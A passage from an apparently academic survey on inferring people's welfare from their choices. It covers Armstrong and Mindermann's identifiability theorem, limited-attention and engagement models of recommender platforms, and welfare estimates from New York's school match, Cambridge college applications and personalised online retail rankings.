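An analyst can separate the immediate reward from the later one with records of the same person in two settings where the same actions have different consequences. It also helps to learn some of the rewards another way, such as by asking Cleo how much she enjoys the sessions. But the analyst also has to know what the person believes. A benefit of 2 points could come from a pass worth 4 points and a belief that revision raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points, or from a pass worth 8 and a belief that it raises the chance by 25.

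Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that reinforcement learning researchers usually have a simulator and can vary the consequences of choices as much as they like, whereas economists mostly have records of what happened. A school, for example, can't cancel exams at random to find out why its pupils revise. Even if it could, a planner would need evidence beyond their choices to tell whether Cleo is worse off than Ben, because adding the same constant to Cleo's reward at every step would change none of her choices, as long as all her plans lasted equally long.

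## Theories of welfare when people choose badly

Cleo's attendance record was hard to interpret even assuming that she does whatever is worth most to her. But people also skip revision they know they need, and scroll for an hour when they meant to scroll for five minutes. In this section, utility means well-being, which people's choices may fail to maximise. An analyst then has to use one record of behaviour to infer both what is good for a person and how that person's choices depend on it.

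### Goals and decision procedures

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's goals from their biases. They represent the goals as a reward function, and the procedure that turns goals into actions, including all the person's biases, as a planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce exactly the observed behaviour.

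The smallest case is someone who always picks X when offered X or Y.

| Explanation | Decision procedure | Utility of X and Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Picks the better option | 1 and 0 | X |
| Systematic error | Picks the worse option | 0 and 1 | Y |
| Habit | Picks X whatever it is worth | Any numbers | Unknown |

All three explanations predict X every time. Watching people in new settings helps when they choose consistently, but it may not help here, because whatever the person does, they may have wanted it, wanted the opposite, or done it out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever an algorithm does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some goals compatible with the person's behaviour.

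Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't single out the right explanation of behaviour. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Most people would dismiss systematic error as far-fetched, but this result means they can't justify doing so just by preferring the simplest explanation.

1. Any compatible planner and reward function determine the behaviour. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, and it can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.
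2. A few lines added to a program for the behaviour produce versions of all three explanations. In the liking version, for example, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else.
3. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which needs only two extra minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Cleo wants to pass her exam or wants to fail and is very bad at failing.

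Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the three above, mainly because a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could have the shortest program.

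They conclude that analysts need normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, because observation can't supply these. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. Asking Cleo what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and analysts have to assume that it is honest and well informed. Welfare analysis is still possible, since the theorem allows absurd decision procedures that nobody would take seriously. But every theory below has to exclude most of them by assumption, and its conclusions about welfare depend on how good that assumption is.

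### Counting only choices that never conflict

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a welfare criterion that assumes very little about how people decide. As Patel summarises it in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025), one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose Cleo makes the following choices about how to spend an afternoon. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) uses the same pattern, with letters for the options.

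| Options | Cleo's choice |
|---|---|
| Revision, football | Revision |
| Football, videos | Football |
| Revision, videos | Videos |
| Revision, football, videos | Revision |

The student never picks football when she could revise, so the criterion ranks revision above football. She never picks videos when she could play football, so it ranks football above videos. But she picks videos over revision when those are her only options, and revision over videos when football is also available, so the criterion ranks neither of those two above the other. Combining the first two rankings would put revision above videos, which contradicts her choice when only those two are available. A school deciding whether to block video sites during revision therefore can't use the criterion to compare revision with videos.

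Random variation makes such gaps more common. Under the logit model, everyone sometimes picks the worse option, so with enough records the criterion would not rank any options.

The criterion can also be wrong when it does give a ranking. Patel cites an objection by Masatlioglu and colleagues, who study people who don't notice every option. If revision is listed on the front of a noticeboard and football on the back, a pupil who never looks at the back will always choose revision, and the criterion will rank revision higher even if she would rather play football. A consistent habit or error has the same effect. In the smallest case, the criterion ranks X above Y under all three explanations.

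Analysts who use this approach often set aside choices they have reason to distrust. Patel describes an experiment by Chetty and colleagues in which shoppers bought less when the displayed price included sales tax than when the tax appeared only at the till. Chetty and colleagues assumed that shoppers maximised utility when the price included the tax. This assumption is normative but easy to accept, since few people would say they wanted to overlook a tax. It is much harder to decide which of Cleo's four choices to set aside.

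### Models of limited rationality

The analyst could instead specify how Cleo decides. Akgün and Gerasimou fit three well-known models to the pattern above.

| Model | How it explains her choices | Her implied ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Football rules out videos before she applies her preferences | Videos, revision, football |
| Limited attention | She overlooks revision when the only other option is videos, and overlooks videos when she has all three | Revision, football, videos |
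| Overwhelming choice | She overlooks football whenever she could revise, and overlooks videos too when she has all three | Football, videos, revision |

All three fit perfectly, and each implies a different favourite. Akgün and Gerasimou find 12 versions of shortlisting, 11 of limited attention and 6 of overwhelming choice that produce the same four choices.

To narrow these down, they discard any version if another fits equally well and is closer to rational choice, for example because it has the person considering more of the options. They tested this on two experiments in which people chose repeatedly from sets of up to four or five options. Most people's choices were consistent with a single ranking. Among the rest, the two attention models fitted more people than shortlisting did, but they also fitted more sets of random choices, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. The selection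 rule often removed thousands of versions in the four-option experiment and hundreds of thousands in the five-option one. The attention models still generally left several versions, whereas treating the inconsistencies as mistakes typically gave a single ranking. The rule assumes that people are as rational as their choices allow, which is a sensible convention but can't be confirmed from the choices.

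Patel's own model gives a definite answer from ordinary sales data by assuming that everyone has the same preferences. Shoppers differ only in attention, with each ignoring products priced above a personal threshold. The usual random utility models, such as the logit model, instead assume that shoppers notice every product but differ in their tastes.

Suppose 60% of shoppers buy a product at £4, 40% buy it at £6, and the share falls steadily to zero at £10. The table gives the loss from raising the price from £4 to £6 under each model.

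| Shoppers | Share | Loss if tastes differ | Loss if attention differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at both prices | 40% | £2 | £2 |
| Stop buying | 20% | £1 on average | £6 |
| Never buy | 40% | £0 | £0 |
| Everyone | 100% | £1 on average | £2 on average |

When the price rises from £4 to £6 and tastes differ, the people who stop buying lose little, because they valued the product at between £4 and £6. In Patel's model, everyone values it at £10, the lowest price at which nobody buys. People stop buying because they no longer consider the product, so they each lose £6, the difference between its £10 value and the £4 they used to pay.

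Patel proves that any sales data that fit a random utility model without income effects also fit the attention model. The attention model implies losses at least as large as those the random utility model implies. Real shoppers probably differ in both tastes and attention, as Patel says, and it is often impossible to tell from sales data how much they differ in each.

### Impulse and engagement

Someone who eats nearly all the crisps at a party may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of online platforms. In the model, the platform aims only to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement, measured by the length of a visit. Any harm to users therefore comes from misreading their behaviour, not from a wish to sell advertising.

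Each user has an impulsive system and a reflective system, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1 and system 2. The user goes through posts or videos one at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it still wants more.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
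- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system. The user then goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes.

After an item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive system, the reflective system decides whether the user stays or leaves. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the time that the impulsive system will waste.

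A visit therefore has two parts. While the reflective system wants more, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net gain of v − W. After that, the user sees another p/(1 − p) items on impulse, each at a cost of W. Adding the two parts gives

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If utility would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both are zero. In the following examples W is 1.

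| Content | v | q | p | Items per visit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Content that stays interesting for longer doubles both engagement and utility. Raising moreishness to 0.5 lengthens visits by half but cuts utility by a quarter. A platform that sees only longer visits can't tell which change caused them. If it keeps raising moreishness, visits lengthen until moreishness reaches 0.8, beyond which the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the highest engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

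Padding lowers utility even when users don't act on impulse, as when a long series of videos explains what a single short one could have. According to one of their theorems, whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available, it is either more moreish or padded, meaning that it is interesting for longer but less valuable per item.

Content that is more moreish isn't always worse, because it may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose v is 3 + 2p instead of 3. Utility then rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. A platform that maximises engagement would raise p to about 0.88, where utility is zero. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility.

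To find out which situation they are in, platforms could survey users about their satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. They also suggest comparing satisfaction after long and short visits, but this comparison is easier to misread. With v = 3 and both q and p at 0.5, the expected utility of a visit with t items is 1.5 + 0.5t, so users are more satisfied after longer visits. Yet removing all the moreishness would raise average utility from 3 to 4. Longer visits look better because they are often longer as a result of the user staying interested.

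### Return visits and ratings

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back instead of how long they stay. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that each visit raises the rate of later visits for a while, and that the effect of moreish content fades faster than the effect of useful content. The number of extra visits per day, t days after a visit, is

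α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

where the first term is for impulse and the second for utility. Each α is the total number of extra visits, and each β is the speed at which the effect fades, with β₁ larger than β₂. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0.1, the impulsive effect is down to 14% of its initial strength after one day, while the other effect is still at 90%. After a week the impulsive effect has practically gone, and the other is at about half strength. The method compares the content of each visit with the timing of later ones to estimate which items appeal to a user's impulses and which are useful to them.

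Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the timing of visits identifies both effects. They recovered both from simulated data but have not tested the method on real users. Even with perfect data, the timing would show only that one effect fades quickly and the other slowly, and calling the slow one "utility" is a normative assumption. They exclude long-term addiction from the model because a lasting compulsion would look like lasting value. The method could also miss value, since a video that teaches someone to fix a tap may give them no reason to come back.

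*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses ratings as the extra source of information. In its model, each option has an enrichment, which is its real value to the person, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. In this example, Cleo puts a weight of 0.25 on enrichment and 0.75 on temptation.

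| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lecture | 8 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Documentary | 6 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Studying | 9 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |

A video site can recommend the lecture or the documentary. If Cleo would otherwise be studying, the site should recommend the lecture, because she will ignore it and keep studying, which gives her an enrichment of 9. The documentary would tempt her away from studying and leave her with 6. But if she would otherwise be gambling, the site should recommend the documentary, because she would ignore the lecture and keep gambling. The most enriching item therefore isn't always the best one to recommend. One of the researchers, for example, rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

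Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, at each step, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user might do instead. To estimate enrichment, they assume that people give it more weight when rating an item than when choosing one. Their method also requires a survey of how worthwhile people's other activities are.

Their method beat recommendations based on ratings or clicks alone, both with simulated users and data from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. MovieLens doesn't record which recommendations people saw and passed over, so the researchers simulated this. They also treated ratings as pure enrichment and used their own fitted model to predict what people would watch. These tests show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but not that ratings measure what is good for people, who may give a film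 five stars because critics admire it.

### Reflection, impulse and paternalism

Both the engagement model and the temptation model favour reflection over impulse by assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that we could say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the reflective system's preferences as the "actual" ones. Anwar and colleagues don't define enrichment exactly, and allow it to be a stated preference, a long-term benefit or some other value.

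One argument for putting reflection above impulse is that people consider the whole evening when they reflect, but respond only to the next video when they act on impulse. Another is that users themselves, not a planner, put reflection first when they regret how they spent their time or turn on a reminder to take a break.

But acting on impulse can be good for people. The formula for utility gives no value to items seen after the reflective system has had enough, even if the user enjoys them. If a planner values that enjoyment at 1.5 points per item, content with a moreishness of 0.5 has a utility of 4.5 instead of 3. Content with no moreishness still has a utility of 4, so the ranking of the two reverses, although users behave the same way as before. A planner who defines utility as satisfaction has good reason to count the enjoyment. A planner could also give some weight to each system,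 but would then have to choose welfare weights within one person as well as between people.

Reflective judgements can be wrong too. People may feel guilty about harmless pleasures, or overestimate how much they will enjoy a four-hour film. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and another study in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. If reflective judgements depend on how people are asked, a planner who defers to them still has to decide which ones to use.

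Even a planner who is right about what is good for people may be accused of paternalism, or interfering with their choices for their own good. The video site in the example shows Cleo a lecture because it expects her to get bored and go back to her books. She never asked for this, and may reasonably feel that how she spends the evening is up to her. Defenders can reply that the site has to recommend something, and that it is following her own considered view of what is worthwhile, not the company's. The second reply depends on how accurately the company has estimated that view, and the estimate rests on assumptions that Cleo has probably never seen.

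Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a problem for both planners and their critics, because it implies that behaviour alone can't establish whether someone has made a mistake. Leaving people alone on the grounds that their choices show what is good for them therefore also requires a normative assumption. An opponent of paternalism can avoid that assumption by arguing that adults have a right to make their own mistakes, however well a planner can predict them. This view is not welfarist in Bossert's sense, because it gives weight to who made the decision as well as to how well off people are.

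Letting users choose how the system treats them avoids much of the objection, but the designer may still have to decide between a user's impulsive and considered choices. Someone might set a daily limit on Sunday afternoon and try to cancel it at midnight on Monday. Obeying the latest instruction favours impulse, while refusing to cancel the limit overrides the user. Delaying the cancellation until the next morning gives the user time to reflect and still leaves the decision to them.

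## Estimates of welfare from records of real choices

Most economists who estimate welfare from administrative records set aside worries about impulse and error and assume that people choose what is best for them. This section therefore uses "utility" in its choice sense again. The assumption lets economists estimate how much better one way of allocating school places is than another. The usual procedure has five steps.

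1. Write an equation for the utility of each option to each person. It combines facts on file, such as a school's exam results and the pupil's grades, with a random part for tastes the file doesn't show.
2. Specify how utilities lead to the recorded choices, for instance by assuming that people list schools in order of utility.
3. Fix a common unit by choosing something that people would rather have less of, such as price, rent or distance, and measuring everything else against it.
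4. Find the values of the unknown numbers in the equation that best fit the records.
5. Simulate a different rule for allocating places, and compare the average utility under each.

### New York's high school match

About 80,000 teenagers a year apply to New York City's regular high schools. Until 2003 they could list five programmes out of more than 600, and schools sent out their own offers. Roughly a fifth of applicants received several offers in the first round, while half received none. There was time for only three rounds of letters, and the city placed 37% of students by hand, usually close to home. In autumn 2003 it switched to a central match that gives each student a single offer. *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) uses records from both systems to estimate how much students gained from the switch.

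The match uses deferred acceptance, an algorithm that Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Students rank up to 12 programmes, and each programme ranks its applicants by priority, with a lottery to break ties. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo apply to three schools with one place each. The third school, Hill, will take anyone.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's ranking | Park | North | Hill |
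| Ben's ranking | Park | Hill | North |
| Cleo's ranking | North | Park | Hill |
| Priority at Park | Cleo | Ben | Ada |
| Priority at North | Ada | Cleo | Ben |

1. All three apply to their first choice. Park provisionally accepts Ben and rejects Ada, and North provisionally accepts Cleo.
2. Ada applies to North, where she has priority over Cleo, so North takes Ada and drops Cleo.
3. Cleo applies to Park, where she has priority over Ben, so Park takes Cleo and drops Ben.
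4. Ben applies to Hill and gets in. Nobody is left without a place, so all the provisional places become final.

Ada lost nothing by trying Park first, because North treated her as it would have if she had ranked it first. This is why no student can do better than to rank schools truthfully, as long as the list has room for all the schools they want. Under the old system, schools could see the whole list, and some said they would consider only students who ranked them first. A student who put a school that was unlikely to admit them first could therefore miss out on their second choice as well.

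Deferred acceptance doesn't always find the best outcome for students, because it never lets a student with lower priority take a place that another student prefers to their own. Ada and Cleo would both like to swap places, but Ben prefers Park to Hill, and the swap would give Park to someone with lower priority than him.

### From rankings to miles

Because truthful ranking is the best strategy in the new match, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues treat the lists from its first year as true preferences. They have 542,666 ranked choices by 69,907 students. In simplified form, their equation is

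utility = quality of the programme + fit with the student + unexplained taste − distance in miles

The fit term allows, for example, students with high maths scores to care more about a school's maths results. The last term gives each mile a utility of −1, so all utilities are in miles. If a student is indifferent between two schools and one is 4 miles farther away, then apart from distance, the farther school is worth 4 miles more to that student.

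Many students have similar recorded characteristics but live in different places. Suppose that 64% of students who live equally far from Park and North rank Park higher, and that students who live 4 miles farther from Park than from North split evenly. Park is then worth 4 miles more than North to the average student. The analyst set the amount of noise by convention in the earlier logit examples, but here fixes how much each mile counts against a school and estimates the noise. The estimate is large, with the unexplained tastes having a standard deviation of about 7.9 miles.

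This reasoning assumes that students with the same recorded characteristics have the same mix of unexplained tastes wherever they live. The assumption fails when families move to be near a school they like. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues say the model then probably underestimates the value of a place at a nearby school.

### How close the match came to the best assignment

The researchers measured average utility in miles and simulated two extreme assignments for comparison. One sends every student to the closest school with space. The other is the utilitarian assignment, which maximises average utility and ignores all of the schools' constraints except the number of places. The average student would be willing to travel an extra 18.96 miles to have the utilitarian assignment instead of the closest school.

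| Assignment | Miles above closest school | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Closest school with space | 0 | 0% |
| Old system, if students ranked truthfully | 4.61 | 24% |
| Old system, if students ranked as well as possible | 6.69 | 35% |
| New match | 15.23 | 80% |
| New match, plus swaps that respect priorities | 15.34 | 81% |
| New match, plus swaps that ignore priorities | 15.85 | 84% |
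| Utilitarian assignment | 18.96 | 100% |

The new match raised average utility, measured in miles, by 8.54 to 10.62, depending on how students had ranked schools under the old system. It did this even though it assigned students to schools farther from home, 4.05 miles away on average instead of 3.36. Most of the improvement came from placing fewer students by hand. On Staten Island, where the city had placed 88% of students by hand, the estimated gain was 22.62 miles, compared with 5.10 in Manhattan.

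Refining the algorithm would achieve much less. Swaps that respect schools' priorities raise average utility by only 0.11 miles, and swaps that ignore them, like the one between Ada and Cleo, add about half a mile. Even after all these swaps, average utility is 3.11 miles short of the utilitarian assignment. To close that gap, the city would have to overrule schools' priorities and learn how strongly students prefer one school to another, which their rankings don't show.

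The percentages are more reliable than the estimates in miles. If a student's unexplained tastes for about 500 programmes were independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.9 miles, their favourite would be worth about 24 miles more than the average programme. A large part of the 18.96 miles therefore depends on the tail of the curve, whose shape the researchers assumed. When they included only the programmes each student was eligible for, the standard deviation rose to 10.1 miles. But the new match still achieved more than three-quarters of the possible gain, as it did in every other version of the model.

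Some of the evidence for an improvement does not depend on a utility equation. Under the new match, the share of students who left the city's public schools after assignment fell from 8.5% to 6.4%, and the share who enrolled at a different public school from the one assigned fell from 18.6% to 11.4%. Test scores and graduation rates also rose among the kinds of students most likely to have been placed by hand under the old system. However, these comparisons are between one year's students and the next, and the city was also opening new small schools at the time.

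### What a mile costs different families

An analyst can measure utility in miles or in points without changing the predictions of one family's choices, but the unit matters when adding up utility across families. This problem arises, for example, when two families want the last place at a distant school.

| Family | Gain from the place in points | Cost of a mile in points | Gain in miles |
|---|---|---|---|
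| Has a car | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Has no car | 10 | 2 | 5 |

A planner who maximises total gains measured in miles gives the place to the family with the car, although the other family would gain more welfare from it. Measuring gains in miles weights each family's welfare by 1 divided by the welfare it loses per mile travelled, much as measuring them by willingness to pay favours the rich.

This affects what the New York estimates show about fairness. Students from the richest quarter of neighbourhoods gained the equivalent of 12.02 miles from the new match, and those from the poorest quarter gained 8.81. If a mile of travel burdens poorer students more than about 1.4 times as much as richer ones, the poorer students gained more. Rankings can't settle this because they don't show how one family's gain in welfare compares with another's. The finding of an overall improvement is more secure, because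 students of every race, borough and income group in the study gained on average, so the total is a gain whatever positive weights those groups are given.

### Strategic and mistaken rankings

Under the old system, a list was more like a bet than a statement of preferences. Suppose Ben values his fallback school at 0 miles, Hill at 6 and Park at 10. If he lists Park first, he has a 30% chance of getting in and, if he doesn't, a 20% chance at Hill, which favours applicants who rank it first. If he lists Hill first, he has a 90% chance there and no chance at Park.

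Park first: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 6 = 3.84

Hill first: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

Ben does better to list Hill first. An analyst who reads his list as truthful will conclude that he prefers Hill, but one who knows his chances of admission can infer only that Park is worth less than about 2.5 times as much to him as Hill. The inference puts a limit on how strongly he could prefer Park, which a truthful ranking of the two schools would not reveal. But it is correct only if Ben also knew his chances. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman asked parents in New Haven what they believed their chances were. Nikhil Agarwal and Somaini have studied when analysts can still identify preferences from lists submitted to systems that reward strategy.

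Nobody had asked New York's parents whether the rankings were truthful, so Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues considered two extremes. If students ranked truthfully under the old system, the new match was worth 10.62 miles more to them. To model students who ranked strategically instead, the researchers estimated each student's chances from past offers and looked for the list that would serve the student best. There were more than 85 trillion possible lists, too many to check, so they let each simulated student pick from their favourite 10, 15 or 20 programmes. Ranking strategically was then worth 1.57, 1.94 and 2.08 miles more than ranking truthfully, respectively. The shrinking increases suggest that a full search would add little. Subtracting 2.08 from 10.62 gives the lower estimate of 8.54 miles.

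Students may also misrank schools when honesty is the best strategy. In New York's new match, they were more likely to get the last school on their list than the one before it. This could mean that they put a safe option at the bottom, as people do in laboratory experiments when lists are short. They could also have ranked honestly, because students often have priority at schools in their own neighbourhood and may see no point in listing anything below the local school. About 20% of students used all 12 lines, and some of them may have left out popular schools to make room. Choices also depend on what parents know. When Hastings and Weinstein sent parents in Charlotte clear facts about schools, the share asking to change schools rose by about 6.6%, though with a standard error of 3.6.

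To check how much such behaviour matters, the researchers re-estimated the model three times, once without students' last choices, once without the students who had filled all 12 lines, and once with only the top three choices. The main result held each time. This suggests that these particular mistakes don't explain the result, but the checks wouldn't reveal a mistake that affects whole lists, such as a widespread false belief about which schools are good.

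### Average losses without a model of tastes

Estimates like New York's depend on an assumed distribution of tastes. Debopam Bhattacharya, an economist at Cambridge, has developed methods that don't need this assumption for the simpler question of what people lose when the price of one product rises.

Take the earlier example in which 60% of shoppers buy at £4 and 40% at £6. Suppose the price goes up from £4 to £6 and we give a shopper £1 in compensation. She is still worse off if she would rather have bought the product for £5 with the extra pound in her pocket than go without it. The share of people who lose more than £1 is therefore the share who would buy at £5 with £1 more income. The same argument works for every amount up to £2, and adding up these shares gives

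average loss = ∫ q(p, y + p − p₀) dp, from p₀ to p₁

Here q(p, y) is the share of people with income y who buy at price p, and the price rises from p₀ to p₁. If small changes in income don't affect demand, the formula gives the area under the demand curve between the two prices. In the example, that area is £2 × 0.5, or £1 per person. The formula holds for any mix of tastes and requires only average demand at each price and income.

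A method that relaxes the assumptions about tastes still assumes that choices track welfare, which requires shoppers to notice the product and judge it correctly. Patel's attention model, applied to the same sales data, gave an estimated loss twice as large.

### When one person's choice affects another's chances

The formula also assumes that buyers don't affect one another. Bhattacharya and Makiranta (2026), in *Discrete Choice under Congestion*, study cases where they do, such as roads that slow down as more people drive. Their data cover 25,325 British applicants to Cambridge University in six subjects between 2013 and 2017. Each applicant applies through one college, and the chance of an offer falls as more people apply there. They multiply the chance of an offer by the value of a place at that college, use a logit model for the choice between colleges, and take weekly rent as the common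 unit.

Colleges also differ in ways that are missing from the data, such as how pretty they are. A college is equally pretty for lawyers and engineers, but its number of places and its distance from the department vary by subject. The researchers can therefore compare subjects within a college to separate the effects of places and distance from the college's general appeal.

Analysing a new policy is harder than usual because each applicant's best choice depends on what the others do, so the policy could have several possible outcomes. Bhattacharya and Makiranta prove that only one outcome is possible if extra applicants make the colleges they go to less attractive relative to the rest. If there were two, some colleges would have more applicants in the second than in the first. Those colleges would be relatively less attractive in the second, so nobody would have a reason to move to them.

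They then simulate two policies. In the first, the university allocates applicants to colleges at random, and everybody loses. The median loss is equivalent to £94.84 a week in rent for men and £61.54 for women.

Even applicants to the most crowded colleges lose from random allocation. Suppose two colleges, Old and New, have 100 places each, and 800 people apply to Old and 200 to New. The chance of an offer is 12.5% at Old and 50% at New. If the university instead assigns half the applicants to each college at random, the chance is 20% at both. But an applicant who wants Old has only a 50% chance of being sent there, so she has a 10% chance of a place at Old and a 10% chance of one at New. She could have had the same odds under free choice by picking Old with a probability of 80% and New with a probability of 20%. She chose to apply to Old instead, so random allocation can't be better for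 her.

This argument works for any tastes, as long as applicants know the chances and the model describes them correctly. The assumptions therefore determine the direction of the result, and the records determine only its size, which also depends on the unit of measurement. Men's choices respond less to rent than women's, so the same loss of utility converts into more pounds for men. Bhattacharya and Makiranta give this as one reason for men's larger losses, along with the wider spread in how much men value different colleges.

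The second policy raises the rent at King's and Trinity, two popular colleges, by £100 a week. Applicants who still apply there pay more if admitted but have a better chance of an offer, while those who apply elsewhere increase competition for places at other colleges. The median man loses the equivalent of £98.27 a week and the median woman gains £27.59. No general argument determines whether applicants gain or lose from this policy, so these figures depend much more on the estimated tastes.

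### Which effects the records can identify

Bhattacharya and Makiranta also work out which welfare effects choice data can identify under congestion. The data can identify the effects of random allocation and of a rent increase, because these depend only on differences in utility between colleges, known changes in rent, and probabilities that the model can calculate. Adding the same constant to every college's value, on the model's logarithmic scale, does not change these effects.

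Records of applicants' choices can't show how much a change to the applicants themselves affects their welfare. Suppose a tutoring scheme improves Cleo's exam grades, which makes a place at every college more valuable to her in the same proportion. She applies to the same college as before, however large the improvement is, so the records can't show how much the scheme is worth to her. A university could use the records to compare ways of allocating applicants, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing them.

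Estimating even the identifiable effects without assuming a shape for the random tastes requires records in which colleges' relative attractions vary very widely. They may not vary enough in the Cambridge records, which is one reason the researchers used the logit model.

A further extension allows applicants to misjudge their chances. If the true chance of an offer is O, they act as if it were

exp(−(−ln O)^γ)

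When γ is 1, applicants see their chances correctly. When it is below 1, they overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. With γ = 0.7, the 12.5% chance at Old feels like 19%, and the 50% chance at New feels like 46%. An applicant who values Old three times as much as New should apply to New, since 3 × 0.125 is less than 0.5. But 3 × 0.19 is more than 0.46, so he applies to Old and gets a quarter less expected value than he would from New. An analyst who assumes the applicant knows the true chances will infer that he values Old at least four times as much as New.

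Bhattacharya and Makiranta prove that, under further conditions, differences in offer rates between subjects can reveal both γ and people's tastes. This separates one kind of mistake from preferences without surveying anyone. The result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the model assumes in advance that people's only possible mistake is to misjudge their chances, and that their misjudgment follows this particular curve. The Cambridge welfare figures above assume that applicants judge their chances correctly.

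### Personalised rankings in online shops

Online shops have an advantage over school districts because they can change the rules for a random sample of customers. One large retailer did this by showing some customers products in a personalised order and others a standard list of bestsellers. Donnelly and colleagues report in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* that personalisation made customers search more and buy more.

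Higher sales don't prove that customers benefited, because the retailer may have steered them towards profitable products. Customers care about consumer surplus, which in this example is what a product is worth to them minus its price and the effort of searching for it.

| Ranking | Worth to her | Price | Cost of searching | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestsellers | £36 | £30 | £2 | £4 |
| Personalised to suit her | £45 | £35 | £4 | £6 |
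| Personalised for profit | £46 | £42 | £4 | £0 |

Both personalised rankings make her search longer and spend more, but only one leaves her better off. To tell them apart, Donnelly and colleagues fitted a model of how customers search and how the retailer orders its products. They found that the algorithm put some weight on profit, but that personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially. The increase in purchases was measured directly in the experiment, whereas the estimated increase in surplus also depends on the model.

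The gains may be small in some settings, and may go mainly to the seller. In another field experiment, Wan, Kumar and Li (2020), in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers*, estimated that a retailer's recommendations created a surplus of $56,631, or 3.8% of sales. The retailer kept two-thirds of it as extra revenue, and customers got the rest, about 1.3% of sales, through lower prices.

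Some people can also lose even when average welfare does not fall. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, note that Donnelly and colleagues found that gains were unevenly distributed. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, tested product ratings in an online experiment that measured participants' earnings directly. Ratings raised earnings when everybody had the same tastes. When tastes differed, average ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour.

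Sellers may also respond to personalisation, and an experiment on a small share of customers could miss this. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, studies hotel bookings on Expedia and describes a trade-off between better matches and price competition. If a website shows a quiet hotel mainly to people who love quiet hotels, the hotel has less reason to keep its price down.

A retailer's records omit some of the customer's costs, such as travel. Uğurel and Yabe give the example of a highly rated restaurant on the other side of town. Suppose the meal is worth £20 more than the bill, but the journey costs £15 in time and fuel. A meal at a local café is worth £10 more than the bill, and the journey costs £2. The diner would gain £5 from the restaurant and £8 from the café. A system that recommends anything with a probable net benefit would suggest the restaurant, whereas one that limits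 regret, the shortfall from the diner's best alternative, might not. Uğurel and Yabe test both rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real diner would have experienced at the place they didn't choose.

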